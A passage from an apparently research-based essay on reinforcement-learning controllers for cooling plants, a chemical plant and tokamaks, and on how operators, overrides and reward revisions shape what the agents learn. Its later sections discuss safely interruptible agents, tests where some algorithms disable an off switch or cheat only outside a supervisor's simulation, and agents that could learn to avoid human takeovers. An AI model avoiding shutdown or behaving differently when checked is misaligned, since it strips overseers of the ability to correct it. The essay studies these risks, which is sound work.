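It is much less clear that BCOOLER could gain by using that information. Chilling early for a busy morning helps only an agent that looks hours ahead, and BCOOLER's energy forecast ends after 15 minutes. If it used electricity at six to prepare for people arriving at eight, the forecast would include the extra electricity but not the later benefit. Within 15 minutes, the load can probably be predicted mostly from present temperatures and flows, so the schedule would add little. This is an inference from the design, and nobody has reported examining the networks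 for signs of office hours.

The managers' constraints contain more information about people, and express it more directly. Facility managers can easily say whether a given situation is unacceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance as a set of inequalities. Some of the constraints were complicated, such as a temperature limit made of nested minimums and maximums over several measurements and values that the managers had picked and might later change. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. At other times the engineers noticed that Trane's fixed rules were doing things forbidden to BCOOLER, and they worked with Trane to relax the limits.

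That is a redesign loop, and it gave the agent a detailed statement of what the managers would tolerate. BCOOLER received these limits as numbers, so it didn't need to infer them from the managers' behaviour and had to learn only the physics of staying within them. For example, when a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where a 45 °F limit applied, BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F so that the main pipe read exactly 45 °F.

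People also chose which networks went into service. Early versions predicted energy use quite accurately but ignored the proposed action, so they were useless for choosing one. The engineers used experts' knowledge, checked against past data, to collect a few dozen relationships that a good network should reproduce. For example, two chillers use more power than one when the load is around 200 tons (about 700 kilowatts of heat), but less when it is 800 tons. The engineers then decided whether to deploy a new network mainly by how well it reproduced these relationships, and accepted somewhat worse predictions in exchange. The experts' knowledge of chillers therefore influenced the agent through the choice of network, although it was never one of the agent's inputs.

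The networks had ignored the actions because of their training data. Trane's fixed rules had produced almost a year of records, about ten times as much as BCOOLER had. But the rules responded to the same conditions in the same way and left many settings constant, so a network could predict the power from the readings alone. Even after other improvements, the networks could not learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. The engineers eventually discarded the rules' data and trained only on BCOOLER's.

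In effect, they discarded a behaviour policy that people had written from experience. They did this because the agent learned more from its own experiments, much as Silver and Sutton would predict, and not for safety reasons. But this change also removed one way the agent might have picked up the engineers' habits.

Finally, the fixed rules ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER's settings took effect only after an operator switched on AI control. Control returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Trane or the BCOOLER team could also disable it by hand whenever they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, a reaction that, unlike the others listed here, nobody had expressed as an inequality beforehand. Someone at Trane then had to switch AI control back on before BCOOLER could resume.

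### Learning from logs, a simulator and a chemical plant

Some operators will not let an agent experiment on a working plant. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller entirely on records from two server rooms in a Chinese data centre, covering about 20 months in one room and 15 in the other. The behaviour policy was a set of conventional controllers, one for each air-cooling unit, which adjust fans and valves according to their own sensors. People tune these controllers by hand.

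With so few data, Zhan and colleagues built some physics into the model. They required its predictions to be consistent whether time runs forwards or backwards, as the basic laws of motion are. The policy then maximises an expression with three terms,

λ*Q*(*s*, π(*s*)) − (π(*s*) − *a*)² − (inconsistency under time reversal)

where *Q* is the estimated long-run reward of taking the policy's action π(*s*) in state *s*, and *a* is the action in the records. (The model applies *Q* to a compressed version of the state and action.) The middle term penalises the policy for departing from what the old controllers did, and λ sets how much the estimated reward counts against it.

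The reward also contains traces of people. It penalises fan speed, valve opening and warm air. Each temperature penalty has the form ln(1 + *e*ˣ), where *x* is the number of degrees above a threshold. The penalty is almost zero five degrees below the threshold and about five at five degrees above it. Zhan and colleagues set one of the thresholds after consulting the engineers on site. They took the weights from the records, scaling each penalty by its average size under the old controllers. If those controllers had run the fans hard, the new agent would be penalised less for doing the same. This may not matter much in practice, because making one temperature penalty five or ten times heavier had little effect on efficiency on a test rig with 22 servers.

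In the data centre, the operator first let the agent run four of the cooling units in each room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. Over more than 2,000 hours of tests in 2024, the units used 14 to 21 percent less energy for each kilowatt-hour the servers consumed than they did under conventional control, and the cold air never exceeded its temperature limit. The agent became more efficient as the servers got busier, while the efficiency of conventional control hardly changed.

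Those servers run a large video-sharing website, so their heat presumably depends on when people watch videos. But the agent receives the servers' power consumption as an input, so it can infer the heat without modeling the viewers. A model of the viewers would help only insofar as it could forecast the load.

In 2024, Meta described a controller it had trained in a simulator. The simulator is a physics-based model of the building, including its geometry, materials, equipment and control strategies, and takes weather and server load as inputs. To train the policy, Meta starts from a situation in the historical data, tries many airflow settings in the simulator, and keeps the ones with the best rewards as examples for the policy to copy. Meta began letting the agent set the airflow at a pilot region in 2021. Over the next few years, the supply fans there used 20 percent less energy on average,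 and the site used 4 percent less water.

The airflow followed daily cycles in the server load, so these data also reflect the behavior of Meta's users. The simulator may well leave out operators, since Meta's description of it does not include a person who takes over. An agent cannot learn to anticipate takeovers in a simulator without them, so someone would have to write a model of an operator before the agent could learn about operators there.

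Data from a distillation column in a Japanese chemical plant contains even fewer traces of people. The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from other hydrocarbons. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* lists changes in temperature, feed composition and heat as disturbances to the process. None of these follows office hours the way a building's cooling load does, although people elsewhere in the plant may well affect the feed.

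Digital Refining's *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant* reported a first field test in which an RL algorithm from the automation company Yokogawa ran the column for 35 days. The algorithm can learn a policy from a small number of trials. After a further test lasting almost a year, Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, would officially adopt it. Yokogawa reported that the algorithm cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40 percent compared with manual control. Operators had been controlling the column by hand because it was difficult to automate, and the agent took over that work.

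The percentages from these trials measure different things against different opponents, and it makes little sense to rank them.

| Plant | Account by | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres, 2018 | Gamble and Gao | Past performance | 12%, later about 30%, less energy per unit of cooling |
| Campus and mixed-use building | Luo and colleagues | Tuned fixed rules on alternate days | 9% and 13% less energy for the chiller plant |
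| Two server rooms, 2024 | Zhan and colleagues | Conventional controllers at similar loads | 14–21% less energy for air-cooling units relative to the servers |
| Data-centre pilot from 2021 | Meta | Earlier airflow control | 20% less fan energy, 4% less water |
| Butadiene column | Yokogawa | Manual control | 40% less steam and carbon dioxide |

The chemical plant has the clearest record of continued use. Yokogawa's undated page *"A world's first" is now routine* describes the controller as an ordinary part of operations there. In 2024 Meta was extending its method to its other existing data centres. Newer projects are still at the trial stage. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reported one that was due to begin in July 2026. Trane Technologies, the partner in BCOOLER, has announced a system based on predictive control. The review *Artificial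 Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (September 2026) concluded that evidence from deployment lags behind the sophistication of the algorithms. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, tests RL alongside language-model agents, which have learned about people long before they are used in a plant.

### What an override can teach

People in a plant are most likely to affect the agent's score by taking over from it. Suppose the agent can choose between two settings. The aggressive setting saves 10 units of energy per five-minute step, but after each step there is a 10 percent chance that an operator takes over permanently, which ends the savings. The mild setting saves 6 units per step and never leads an operator to take over.

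Over *n* steps, the mild setting saves 6*n*. The aggressive setting saves 10 in the first step, 9 on average in the second (because the agent has a 90 percent chance of still being in control), 8.1 in the third, and so on. These add up to 100(1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is always below 100.

| Steps counted | Mild | Aggressive | Aggressive, using only uninterrupted periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (15 minutes) | 18 | 27.1 | 30 |
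| 11 (55 minutes) | 66 | 68.6 | 110 |
| 12 (one hour) | 72 | 71.8 | 120 |
| 24 (two hours) | 144 | 92.0 | 240 |

An agent that looks ahead less than an hour does better with the aggressive setting. An agent that looks ahead 12 steps or more does better with the mild one, which saves 1,728 units over a whole day, compared with 100 for the aggressive setting. So only the agent that looks further ahead has a reason to learn how likely a takeover is, even though both work with the same operator and data.

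The last column shows what happens when engineers clean the data by deleting every period that contains a takeover. The only periods left are those in which the aggressive setting went well. It then appears to save 10 units in every step, and it beats the mild setting over any horizon. Averaging the savings per step up to the moment of the takeover gives the same wrong answer. (Adding them up and counting zero afterwards would not, because the lost savings would still lower the total.)

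Orseau and Armstrong argued in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that an agent should not learn about takeovers at all. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. This reduces the average value of a trip outside to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay in and sort. Nobody intended this result. The person was only protecting the robot from rain, but the robot treated the shutdowns as part of the job. A more capable agent might learn to disable the shutdown button.

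Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its environment. In state *s*, the system takes action *a* with probability

θ*I*(*s*) π_INT(*a*|*s*) + (1 − θ*I*(*s*)) π(*a*|*s*)

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is what it does while interrupted, such as stopping. *I*(*s*) is how likely state *s* is to prompt an interruption, and θ is the probability that the interruption takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the best policy for the uninterrupted task even as θ rises towards 1, which means it should behave as though no one will interrupt it again.

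Some common algorithms already have this property. Q-learning estimates the long-run value *Q*(*s*,*a*) of each action in each state, and after every step it moves the estimate towards

*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′,*a*′)

where the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in the next state *s*′. It assumes that the best action will follow, whatever actually followed. A takeover in the next step therefore doesn't lower the value of the present one. A similar algorithm called Sarsa uses the value of the action that really came next, and if an operator chose that action, the operator's choice enters the estimate. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, though a simple change makes it so.

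The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which it cannot do if an operator always stops it in the same place, so θ has to stay below 1. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions sets θ to 1 − *c*/log *t* after *t* steps. With *c* = 1, the button would still fail about 7 percent of the time after a million five-minute steps, or nine and a half years. A smaller *c* makes failures rarer, but a plant manager is unlikely to accept a stop button that sometimes does nothing by design.

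Orseau and Armstrong also warned, in a footnote, that removing interrupted histories from the data is likely to introduce a bias. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short post, illustrates this with an agent that chooses between two actions and whose data omits every episode that passes through a certain state. Deleting periods from the data in the cooling example causes a similar bias. It does, in a sense, keep the agent ignorant of the operator, but it also makes the agent too optimistic about whatever prompts the operator to intervene.

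*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to any situation where the action carried out differs from the one the agent chose. It distinguished two versions of Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa updates its estimates using the next action its own policy would have taken, while empirical Sarsa uses the action actually taken. The paper also tested an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a policy and keeps those that earn more reward.

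In one test, the agent had to cross a small grid where a supervisor might stop it, unless it first pressed a button that disabled its off switch. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy pressed the button, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not. In another test, a bottle of whisky on the path gave a small reward but made the agent's later moves partly random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank it because they ignored anything that would alter their later actions. An agent that is indifferent to its operator may, for the same reason, be indifferent to damaging itself, so in a plant it could wear out a valve until the valve stops responding.

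A third test is closer to Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about lost audits. The agent could do a task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Before letting it act for real, a supervisor ran its policy in a simulation and blocked it if it cheated there. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa cheated in both places, and the supervisor caught them every time. The evolution strategy learned to do the task properly in the simulation and cheat in reality. It had no model of the supervisor's mind and just kept the variant that scored best. Langlois and Everitt say the agents that got caught are arguably preferable, because they make the flaw obvious.

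What an agent learns from an override also depends on which action the plant logs. Suppose the agent asks for 8 °C and the operator sets 6 °C. If the log records 6 °C as the action, Q-learning treats the episode as evidence about 6 °C and learns nothing about the operator. If it records 8 °C, the water gets colder than the agent requested, and the agent learns to predict the operator's effect as part of the environment. Langlois and Everitt make the same point with their whisky example, where Q-learning would avoid the whisky if it recorded its intended moves instead of its actual ones.

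Ignoring operators has a drawback, however. In the cooling example, a safely interruptible agent would keep choosing the aggressive setting and losing control, saving an average of 100 units a day when it could have saved 1,728. The obvious fix is for the engineers to forbid the aggressive setting. The agent would then receive the operator's judgement as an explicit constraint, which other people can read and argue about, instead of working it out for itself.

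### Would BCOOLER learn to avoid the switch?

BCOOLER's designers did roughly that, whether or not they had interruptibility in mind. Its automatic shutdown is triggered by violations of constraints that the agent already has. By avoiding predicted violations, the agent also avoids most of the shutdowns that violations cause, without needing any data on shutdowns.

Luo and colleagues do not say how training handled the data around an override, so what follows is inference. They excluded the two hours after each handover when they calculated the savings, but this does not show what data the networks were trained on. They trained only on data from periods when BCOOLER was in control, so the training data probably left out what happened after a takeover, when the fixed rules were running the plant. It is unclear whether it included the 15-minute periods that began under BCOOLER and ended under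 the rules.

If training dropped those periods, or averaged the power only up to the takeover, the aggressive setting would have appeared to save 10 units in every step. If training kept them in full, the aggressive setting would save 27.1 units in three steps, or about 9 per step, which is still more than the mild setting's 6. With a 15-minute horizon, the chance of a takeover after each step would have to be nearly 48 percent before the mild setting saved more. On these invented but not outlandish numbers, BCOOLER's energy forecast gave it no reason to avoid the switch either way.

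Dropping the periods would have had the worse side effect of removing the most serious violations from the data, because the automatic shutdown happens when a reading goes well past its limit. Networks trained without these violations would tend to underestimate the risk of the settings that led to them. Cutting each period short at the takeover would mostly avoid this, because the extreme reading comes before the shutdown and would stay in the data.

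BCOOLER learns from what happened after each action and picks the action with the best forecast, so it is more like empirical Sarsa than Q-learning. If its forecasts covered several hours and its training data included takeovers, it would have an incentive to steer the plant away from conditions in which people step in. Its 12 settings for pumps, towers and chillers would not let it disable the switch, but it could learn to keep down the reading that the operator watches most. Langlois and Everitt's proofs cover simple tables of values, so for neural networks with a few months of data this prediction is only a reasonable guess. The agent of Zhan and colleagues looks hours ahead, with γ = 0.99 per step, but it evaluates each state using its own policy's next action, as virtual Sarsa does. If its log recorded the settings the equipment actually used, it would probably ignore takeovers, except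 that it would be penalised for departing from recorded actions, which would then include the operator's.

People also switched BCOOLER off because its recommendations made them uncomfortable, though Luo and colleagues don't report how often. To anticipate this, the agent would have needed enough examples to connect the discomfort with particular readings, and a forecast long enough for the lost savings to affect its choices. It probably had neither. But the engineers learned from these episodes. They sometimes discovered a faulty sensor only after noticing that BCOOLER had lost control of the plant. They built tools to find such faults and worked with Trane to fix them, and the next day's networks then trained on the corrected data.

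## Tokamak control and the goals physicists set

The people who ran BCOOLER had time to watch it and grow uneasy, but a tokamak has to be controlled too quickly for that. Google DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022) describes a tokamak, a machine for nuclear fusion research, as a doughnut-shaped vacuum surrounded by magnetic coils. The coils keep a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons, away from the walls. Physicists like to stretch the plasma vertically because it then holds its heat better, but a stretched plasma is unstable, and any drift up or down grows exponentially. In one experiment on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, the growth rate was over 1,400 per second, so an uncorrected drift would have multiplied by 2.7 every 0.7 milliseconds. A person takes about 200 milliseconds to react. Software sets the coil voltages instead, and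 on TCV it does so 10,000 times a second.

Control still often fails. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked at 251 discharges (single runs of the machine) on a tokamak belonging to the Chinese company ENN. The plasma suddenly collapsed in 95 of them, and runaway vertical movement caused 77 percent of the collapses.

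An agent controlling a tokamak is the least likely to encounter people while it runs, compared with agents in cooling plants, chip layout and robotic laboratories. A discharge on TCV lasts a second or two, and people's working hours don't affect it. People plan the discharge beforehand and examine it afterwards, so they influence the agent mainly through the goals they set.

### Training on a simulated plasma

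Engineers usually control a tokamak by calculating in advance which coil currents should produce the desired plasma shape, then building separate feedback loops for the plasma's position, current and shape. They have to tune the loops so that they don't interfere with one another, and redo much of this work for each new shape. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced the precalculated currents and separate loops with one neural network. The work, by DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, is almost five years old, but later projects still build on its design.

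The agent learned entirely in a simulator. The simulator solves circuit equations for the currents in the coils and the vessel, and an equation for the balance between magnetic force and pressure in the plasma, then computes what TCV's sensors would read. At each step the agent receives 92 measurements (magnetic flux, magnetic field and coil currents) and the targets for that moment, and outputs a voltage for each of the 19 coils.

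Training used two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much future reward an action will bring. Training adjusts the actor towards actions with high estimated reward. The actor must respond within 50 microseconds, so it is small and has no memory. The critic is used only in training, so it can have a memory. A critic without one did worse, even with nearly five times as many parameters. The actor cannot carry information from one step to the next, so it could not distinguish Nayebi's two night engineers unless the current readings differed between them.

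To prepare the actor for a real plasma, Degrave and colleagues added sensor noise and delays to the simulation. At the start of each simulated run, they also drew new values for properties such as the plasma's electrical resistance. They hid these values from the agent, so it had to learn one policy that worked across the whole range. They ran 5,000 copies of the simulator at once, and training usually took one to three days.

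On TCV, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed it over at a preset time to the network, which ran without further tuning. The physicists had considered it reasonable for the plasma's current to be off by 5 kiloamperes and its shape by 2 cm. In the main test, the typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 cm. Agents trained for other targets produced several shapes under study for future reactors. One held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

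A human override would hardly have affected what such an agent learned. Its discount factor γ was 0.99 per step, as in the cooling example, but each step lasted a tenth of a millisecond instead of five minutes. A reward a tenth of a second away therefore counts for about 0.004 percent of an immediate one. Even if training had included a simulated physicist who sometimes pressed a stop button, the agent would have had almost no reason to respond to a possible press more than a few hundredths of a second ahead.

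### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applied the approach to DIII-D, a US national facility in San Diego, where the agent held the plasma in fixed shapes. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026), Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues then trained an agent to follow targets that change during a discharge. One target was the position of the x-point, where the plasma's boundary crosses itself. This position helps determine where the exhaust hits the wall.

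In two discharges on DIII-D, the agent's plasma boundary was off by 2.6 to 3.4 cm on average and the x-point by 2.8 to 6.9 cm. The machine's existing controller is probably more accurate, since its boundary errors in an independent simulator were 1.9 to 2.7 cm, compared with 3.4 to 4.5 cm for the agent. The agent's advantage is that it tolerates broken sensors. Sorokin and colleagues trained it with a random 30 percent of the magnetic sensors blanked out in each run, and 33 of the 114 were unavailable on DIII-D.

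Xing and colleagues gave an agent the narrower task of holding the plasma at the right height. It did so in more than ten discharges on EXL-50U, with typical errors of 1 to 5 mm. This was about as accurate as the existing controller and took less control effort from the coil. The agent had control only during a preset window, after which the ordinary system took over again.

In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) have so far worked only in simulations of the Chinese tokamak EAST. Their agent takes a small plasma resting against the inner wall, raises its current and density, and detaches it from the wall by forming two x-points. It detached the plasma in 86 percent of 1,024 test scenarios and kept it detached to the end in 58 percent.

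Some physicists prefer to keep learned components further from the hardware. In *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026) use a network only to turn a requested shape into coil currents. Conventional controllers then produce those currents, which leaves room for protections between the network and the machine. Wang and colleagues tested this approach on TCV. They say their concerns about RL are the transfer from simulation to reality and the protection of the machine.

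In October 2025, Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced a partnership around SPARC, a tokamak designed to get more energy out of fusion than it takes to heat the plasma. They planned to test ways of running SPARC in TORAX, DeepMind's plasma simulator, and to use RL to look for control strategies. This may lead physicists to set broader goals. Degrave and colleagues had already suggested that an agent with a loosely specified objective could find the configuration that produces the most power. Physicists would then have more to judge afterwards, because they would have specified less in advance.

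### Learning from discharges that people planned

Some tokamak agents learn from models trained on experimental data rather than from equations. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Jaemin Seo and colleagues trained a neural network on past DIII-D discharges to predict an instability that disturbs the magnetic surfaces holding the plasma. Their agent then learned with that network as its environment. On DIII-D, the agent kept the predicted risk of instability below a chosen threshold.

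Physicists planned those past discharges, so their choices are part of the behaviour policy. Suppose they used full heating power only when the vessel walls had just been cleaned, and the instability appeared in 10 percent of those discharges. With dirty walls it would have appeared in 50 percent, but nobody tried this. A model that doesn't receive the state of the walls will predict 10 percent at full power on any day, and an agent trained on that model will use full power too freely. The agent would have learned from the result of a human precaution without representing the precaution or the people who took it. A physics simulator can also be wrong, but not because of how physicists chose past discharges.

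Degrave and colleagues considered using TCV's archive but doubted it would help. Many combinations of voltages can produce the same plasma shape, the records might not be varied enough, and they contain little or nothing about untried shapes.

The DIII-D agent of Sorokin and colleagues falls in between. Its physics comes from a simulator, but its training targets are 120 shapes chosen from over 329,000 recorded on DIII-D between 2014 and 2020. The researchers went through the records in order and added a shape whenever it differed from the last one added by more than 8 cm on average. Because each shape was compared only with the last one added, a shape that physicists kept returning to could enter the set several times. The agent would then have practised that shape more often, so its skill would partly reflect the physicists' habits.

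### One reward, term by term

The reward for this agent is short enough to write out. The designers describe a plasma's boundary by eight points, one of which is the x-point. Let *d*₁ be the average distance of the eight points from their targets and *d*₂ the distance of the x-point from its own target, both in centimetres. Each distance becomes a score between 0 and 1:

φ(*d*) = 2 / (1 + 19^(*d*/8))

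A perfect match scores 1, an error of 4 cm scores 0.37 and an error of 8 cm scores 0.1. With φ₁ and φ₂ as the two scores, the reward is

*r* = (φ₁*e*^(−5φ₁) + φ₂*e*^(−5φ₂)) / (*e*^(−5φ₁) + *e*^(−5φ₂))

This is a weighted average in which the lower score counts for more. In one of the DIII-D discharges, *d*₁ was 3.41 and *d*₂ was 6.91, which give scores of 0.44 and 0.15. The x-point's score is the lower one and gets 82 percent of the weight, so the reward is 0.20. A plain average would be 0.29.

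| Part of the reward | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Target positions in training | Shapes from past discharges, which physicists had planned |
| Target positions in use | The physicists running the experiment |
| The eight points and the separate x-point term | The agent's designers |
| The 8 cm tolerance | The agent's designers |
| The number 19, which makes the score 0.1 at the tolerance | The designers, following a curve already in use on TCV |
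| The −5, which favours the lower score | The designers; Adishchev and colleagues use the same value |

The 19 comes from earlier work on TCV. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) used a curve that gives 1 for a "good" error and 0.1 for a "bad" one. The DIII-D curve is the same, with "good" set at zero and "bad" at 8 cm. On TCV, "bad" was 5 cm and later 2.5 cm for some agents, though TCV is a much smaller machine.

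### What the formula gives away

A reader could learn a fair amount from this formula about the people who wrote it. They care particularly about the x-point, since it counts once among the eight points and again by itself. They would rather have two mediocre results than one excellent and one bad. They hardly distinguish between an error of 15 cm and one of 20 cm. The formula leaves out electricity and wear on the coils, so they either don't mind about those or handle them elsewhere. A reader who knew the field might guess from the 19 which papers they had read.

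Other rewards reveal more or less than this one about what physicists want. Xing and colleagues reward each step by |*Z*ₜ₋₁| − |*Z*ₜ|, the reduction in the plasma's distance from the middle. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the starting error minus the final error, which shows little more than that they want the plasma in the middle. The reward for EAST has about a dozen components, including one that stays at its maximum while every coil is below 95 percent of its rated current and drops steeply once any coil reaches that level. Like the managers' constraints in BCOOLER, this component shows what people are afraid of breaking.

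A reward can also reflect what its designers don't know. Degrave and colleagues knew that their simulator was inaccurate in certain conditions, so they used penalties and ended training runs early to keep the agent away from those conditions. The agent therefore avoided conditions its designers could not model accurately, whether or not they were bad for the plasma.

During training, the agent receives rewards but never sees the formula that produces them. On the real machine it receives no rewards either, since nobody computes them there. The critic has to predict future rewards during training, so it must learn roughly how the score falls with distance from the target. By the broad definition used so far, that is a human model, though a very limited one, because it represents how much error some people said they would accept. The actor retains this only through its effects on which voltages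 it chooses.

The EAST agent seems to have learned one of its designers' numbers in this way. Its reward goes up by one point per step once the plasma has detached from the wall, but detachment counts only while the plasma current is above 100 kiloamperes. In the three test runs that Adishchev and colleagues describe in detail, the final current targets ranged from 217 to 323 kiloamperes, yet the x-points always formed at about 100. Physics may partly explain this, since the three runs began alike. But the threshold alone would give the agent a reason to detach the plasma at that point, and an observer who didn't know the reward formula could have guessed the threshold from the agent's behaviour.

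The agent would gain no extra reward by going further and working out why people chose the number. Once the plasma's state and the target are known, the formula fixes the reward, whatever the designers' reasons were. In the earlier terms, the formula may share many bits of information with its designers' opinions, but the value of knowing those opinions is zero. The one benefit might be faster learning. A person who understands what a task is for needs fewer attempts to learn it, and the same might be true of an agent that could guess the purpose of its reward. That could matter on a real machine, where attempts are expensive, but much less in a simulator that supplies millions of steps.

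### Requests that change

The physicists' targets can change while the formula stays fixed. In 2022 each TCV agent trained for one planned sequence of targets, which the engineers built into the program before the discharge. The newer DIII-D agent takes the target as an input, so physicists can request a different shape each time, or several in a row.

Predicting those requests could be useful because the power supplies limit how quickly the coil currents can change. An agent that knew the next request could start early, much as a cooling plant can pre-cool. Suppose that starting early removes 10 milliseconds of error when the guess is right and adds 10 milliseconds when it is wrong. If physicists who have just moved the x-point inwards move it further inwards 80 percent of the time, guessing "inwards" saves an average of 6 milliseconds per request, but if both directions are equally likely,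 it saves nothing on average.

Sorokin and colleagues trained their agent in the second situation. Every quarter of a second, the simulator drew a new target from the set of 120, regardless of the one before. This was meant to expose the agent to many different transitions, but it also removed any pattern in the order of requests. If an engineer replaced the random draws with real sequences of requests, perhaps to make training more realistic, the pattern would return and the agent would benefit from learning experimenters' habits. To do so, it would need a memory, or at least the previous request as an input. A simpler fix would be to give the agent the whole schedule in advance, which physicists usually have, so that it wouldn't need to guess the next target.

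People's habits can also enter through the software around the agent. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) presents a framework for running learned controllers, including one trained by RL, and compares its levels to the staff of a control room. The lowest level corresponds to the engineers who own the equipment, the middle to the operators who run it, and the top to the experimentalists who request plasmas. Just as an operator may tell an experimentalist that a plan isn't feasible, a middle-level program may reject a request for too much heating power. An agent at the top could learn which requests will be rejected. It would be learning limits that people configured, in a structure modelled on how people work together, but no person would be deciding at the time of each request.

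### How physicists change the reward

Designers rarely get a reward right the first time. In his 2023 slides for a talk with the same title as the 2022 paper, Tracey noted that moving the agents from the simulator to TCV "mostly just worked", but that getting a stable plasma took several rounds of reward design.

Some of the changes to the reward on TCV are documented. The power supplies sometimes got stuck when a coil's current passed through zero, which was hard to simulate, so Degrave and colleagues added a penalty for currents near zero. The new agent learned to apply a high voltage to cross zero quickly. Another agent used a group of shaping coils on the inner side of the vessel in place of a central coil. The reward didn't penalize this, but it put magnetic forces on the machine's structure, so later rewards included a term for keeping the currents in the two central circuits close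 together. The team also added a term to discourage stray x-points outside the plasma.

None of these agents observed a physicist's disapproval. The rejected agent was no longer used, and its successor trained on a formula with an added term for the physicists' objection. Human judgement therefore shaped the agent that was kept, although none of the agents had a model of the reviewers.

Kumar and Garrabrant worried that such a loop could favour flaws that reviewers miss, but they expected the pressure to be much weaker than in training on approval, where it acts at every update. The DIII-D project roughly illustrates the difference. Sorokin and colleagues report several hundred preliminary training runs, and each final run took a million updates. Choosing the best of 300 finished agents conveys at most about 8 bits (log₂ 300) of information about the researchers' preferences.

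That comparison understates how much people influence the agent, because they do more than choose among finished agents. When physicists add a term to the reward, it affects every one of the next million updates. But the loop can't easily teach an agent to please its reviewers in ways they wouldn't endorse, since they have thought about each new term and written it down. On this narrower point, the tokamak work supports Kumar and Garrabrant.

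It also helps that reviewers have measurements to go by. Tracey and colleagues tightened the tolerance for the plasma's boundary, trained new agents and compared them in simulation and on TCV, on a task where the agent only had to hold a simple shape:

| Agent | Boundary error in simulation | Boundary error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| New training software, old tolerance | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
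| New training software, tighter tolerance | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

In simulation, the tighter reward clearly succeeded. On the machine, the agent trained with it did worse than the one with the old tolerance, possibly because the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range it had trained on. Each result comes from a single discharge, so the ranking of the last two could be chance. Still, the test on the machine was a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the agent, the kind of independent audit Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to preserve.

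The audit covers only what people measure. The forces from the central coils would not have appeared in a boundary error. The physicists caught the problem because they looked at the currents and knew what such currents do to the structure; otherwise, the agent would have passed. Rejecting visible flaws can make hidden ones more common when a new term blocks one way to get a high score but leaves a less visible way open. For example, a term that balances two circuits might shift the stress to a part of the machine that nobody monitors. This could happen even if the agent knew nothing about its reviewers.

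The reviewers may also persuade themselves to accept odd behaviour. Around the moment of detachment, the EAST agent stretches the plasma much faster than the targets require, and nearly every version of it does the same. Adishchev and colleagues explain that the bonus for detaching makes the other goals less important at that point, and suggest that the agent has found a smoother and more stable transition. They may be right, but the bonus alone could produce this behaviour. Suppose that stretching the plasma early lowers the tracking score from 0.9 to 0.5 for 30 steps, which loses 12 points, and brings detachment forward by 20 steps, which gains about 20. The agent would then do it even if the transition were no smoother. An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the size of the bonus and measuring stability directly. Without one, the decision to keep the behaviour depends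 on whether a physicist finds the explanation plausible.

### Agents that live through a redesign

In most of these cases, each version of the reward had its own agent. But engineers sometimes save time by continuing to train an old agent under a new reward. Tracey and colleagues did this for a difficult shape with two x-points close together. An agent trained from the start with a strict tolerance for the x-points usually failed, because it rarely got close enough to receive any reward. Training first with a loose tolerance and then with the strict one reduced the x-point error in simulation from 0.67 to 0.29 cm. On TCV, an agent whose reward was tightened this way placed the x-points more accurately than its predecessor, but lost the plasma after 0.58 seconds.

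They also tried changing the reward gradually during a single run on the simpler task from the table, lowering the "bad" error from 10 cm to 2.5 cm over six million updates. The final boundary error was 0.49 cm, little better than the 0.57 cm with the old fixed tolerance and much worse than the 0.20 cm with a strict one throughout. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the critic could not adjust quickly enough to the changing reward. It received different rewards for the same plasma at different times, and its inputs did not indicate that the reward had changed.

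The critic would have made better predictions if its inputs had included how strict the reward currently was. The schedule in that experiment was fixed, so the elapsed training time would have been enough. When physicists revise a reward because of something the agent did, elapsed time doesn't predict the next revision, and the best predictor may be what those physicists dislike. An agent that trains for three days and then stops changing gains nothing from learning what they dislike. An agent that learned on the same machine for years, as Silver and Sutton propose, would go through many revisions. If it were trained to maximize reward over a long enough period, it could gain by avoiding whatever prompts people to make the next one.

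## Chip floorplanning on circuits people designed

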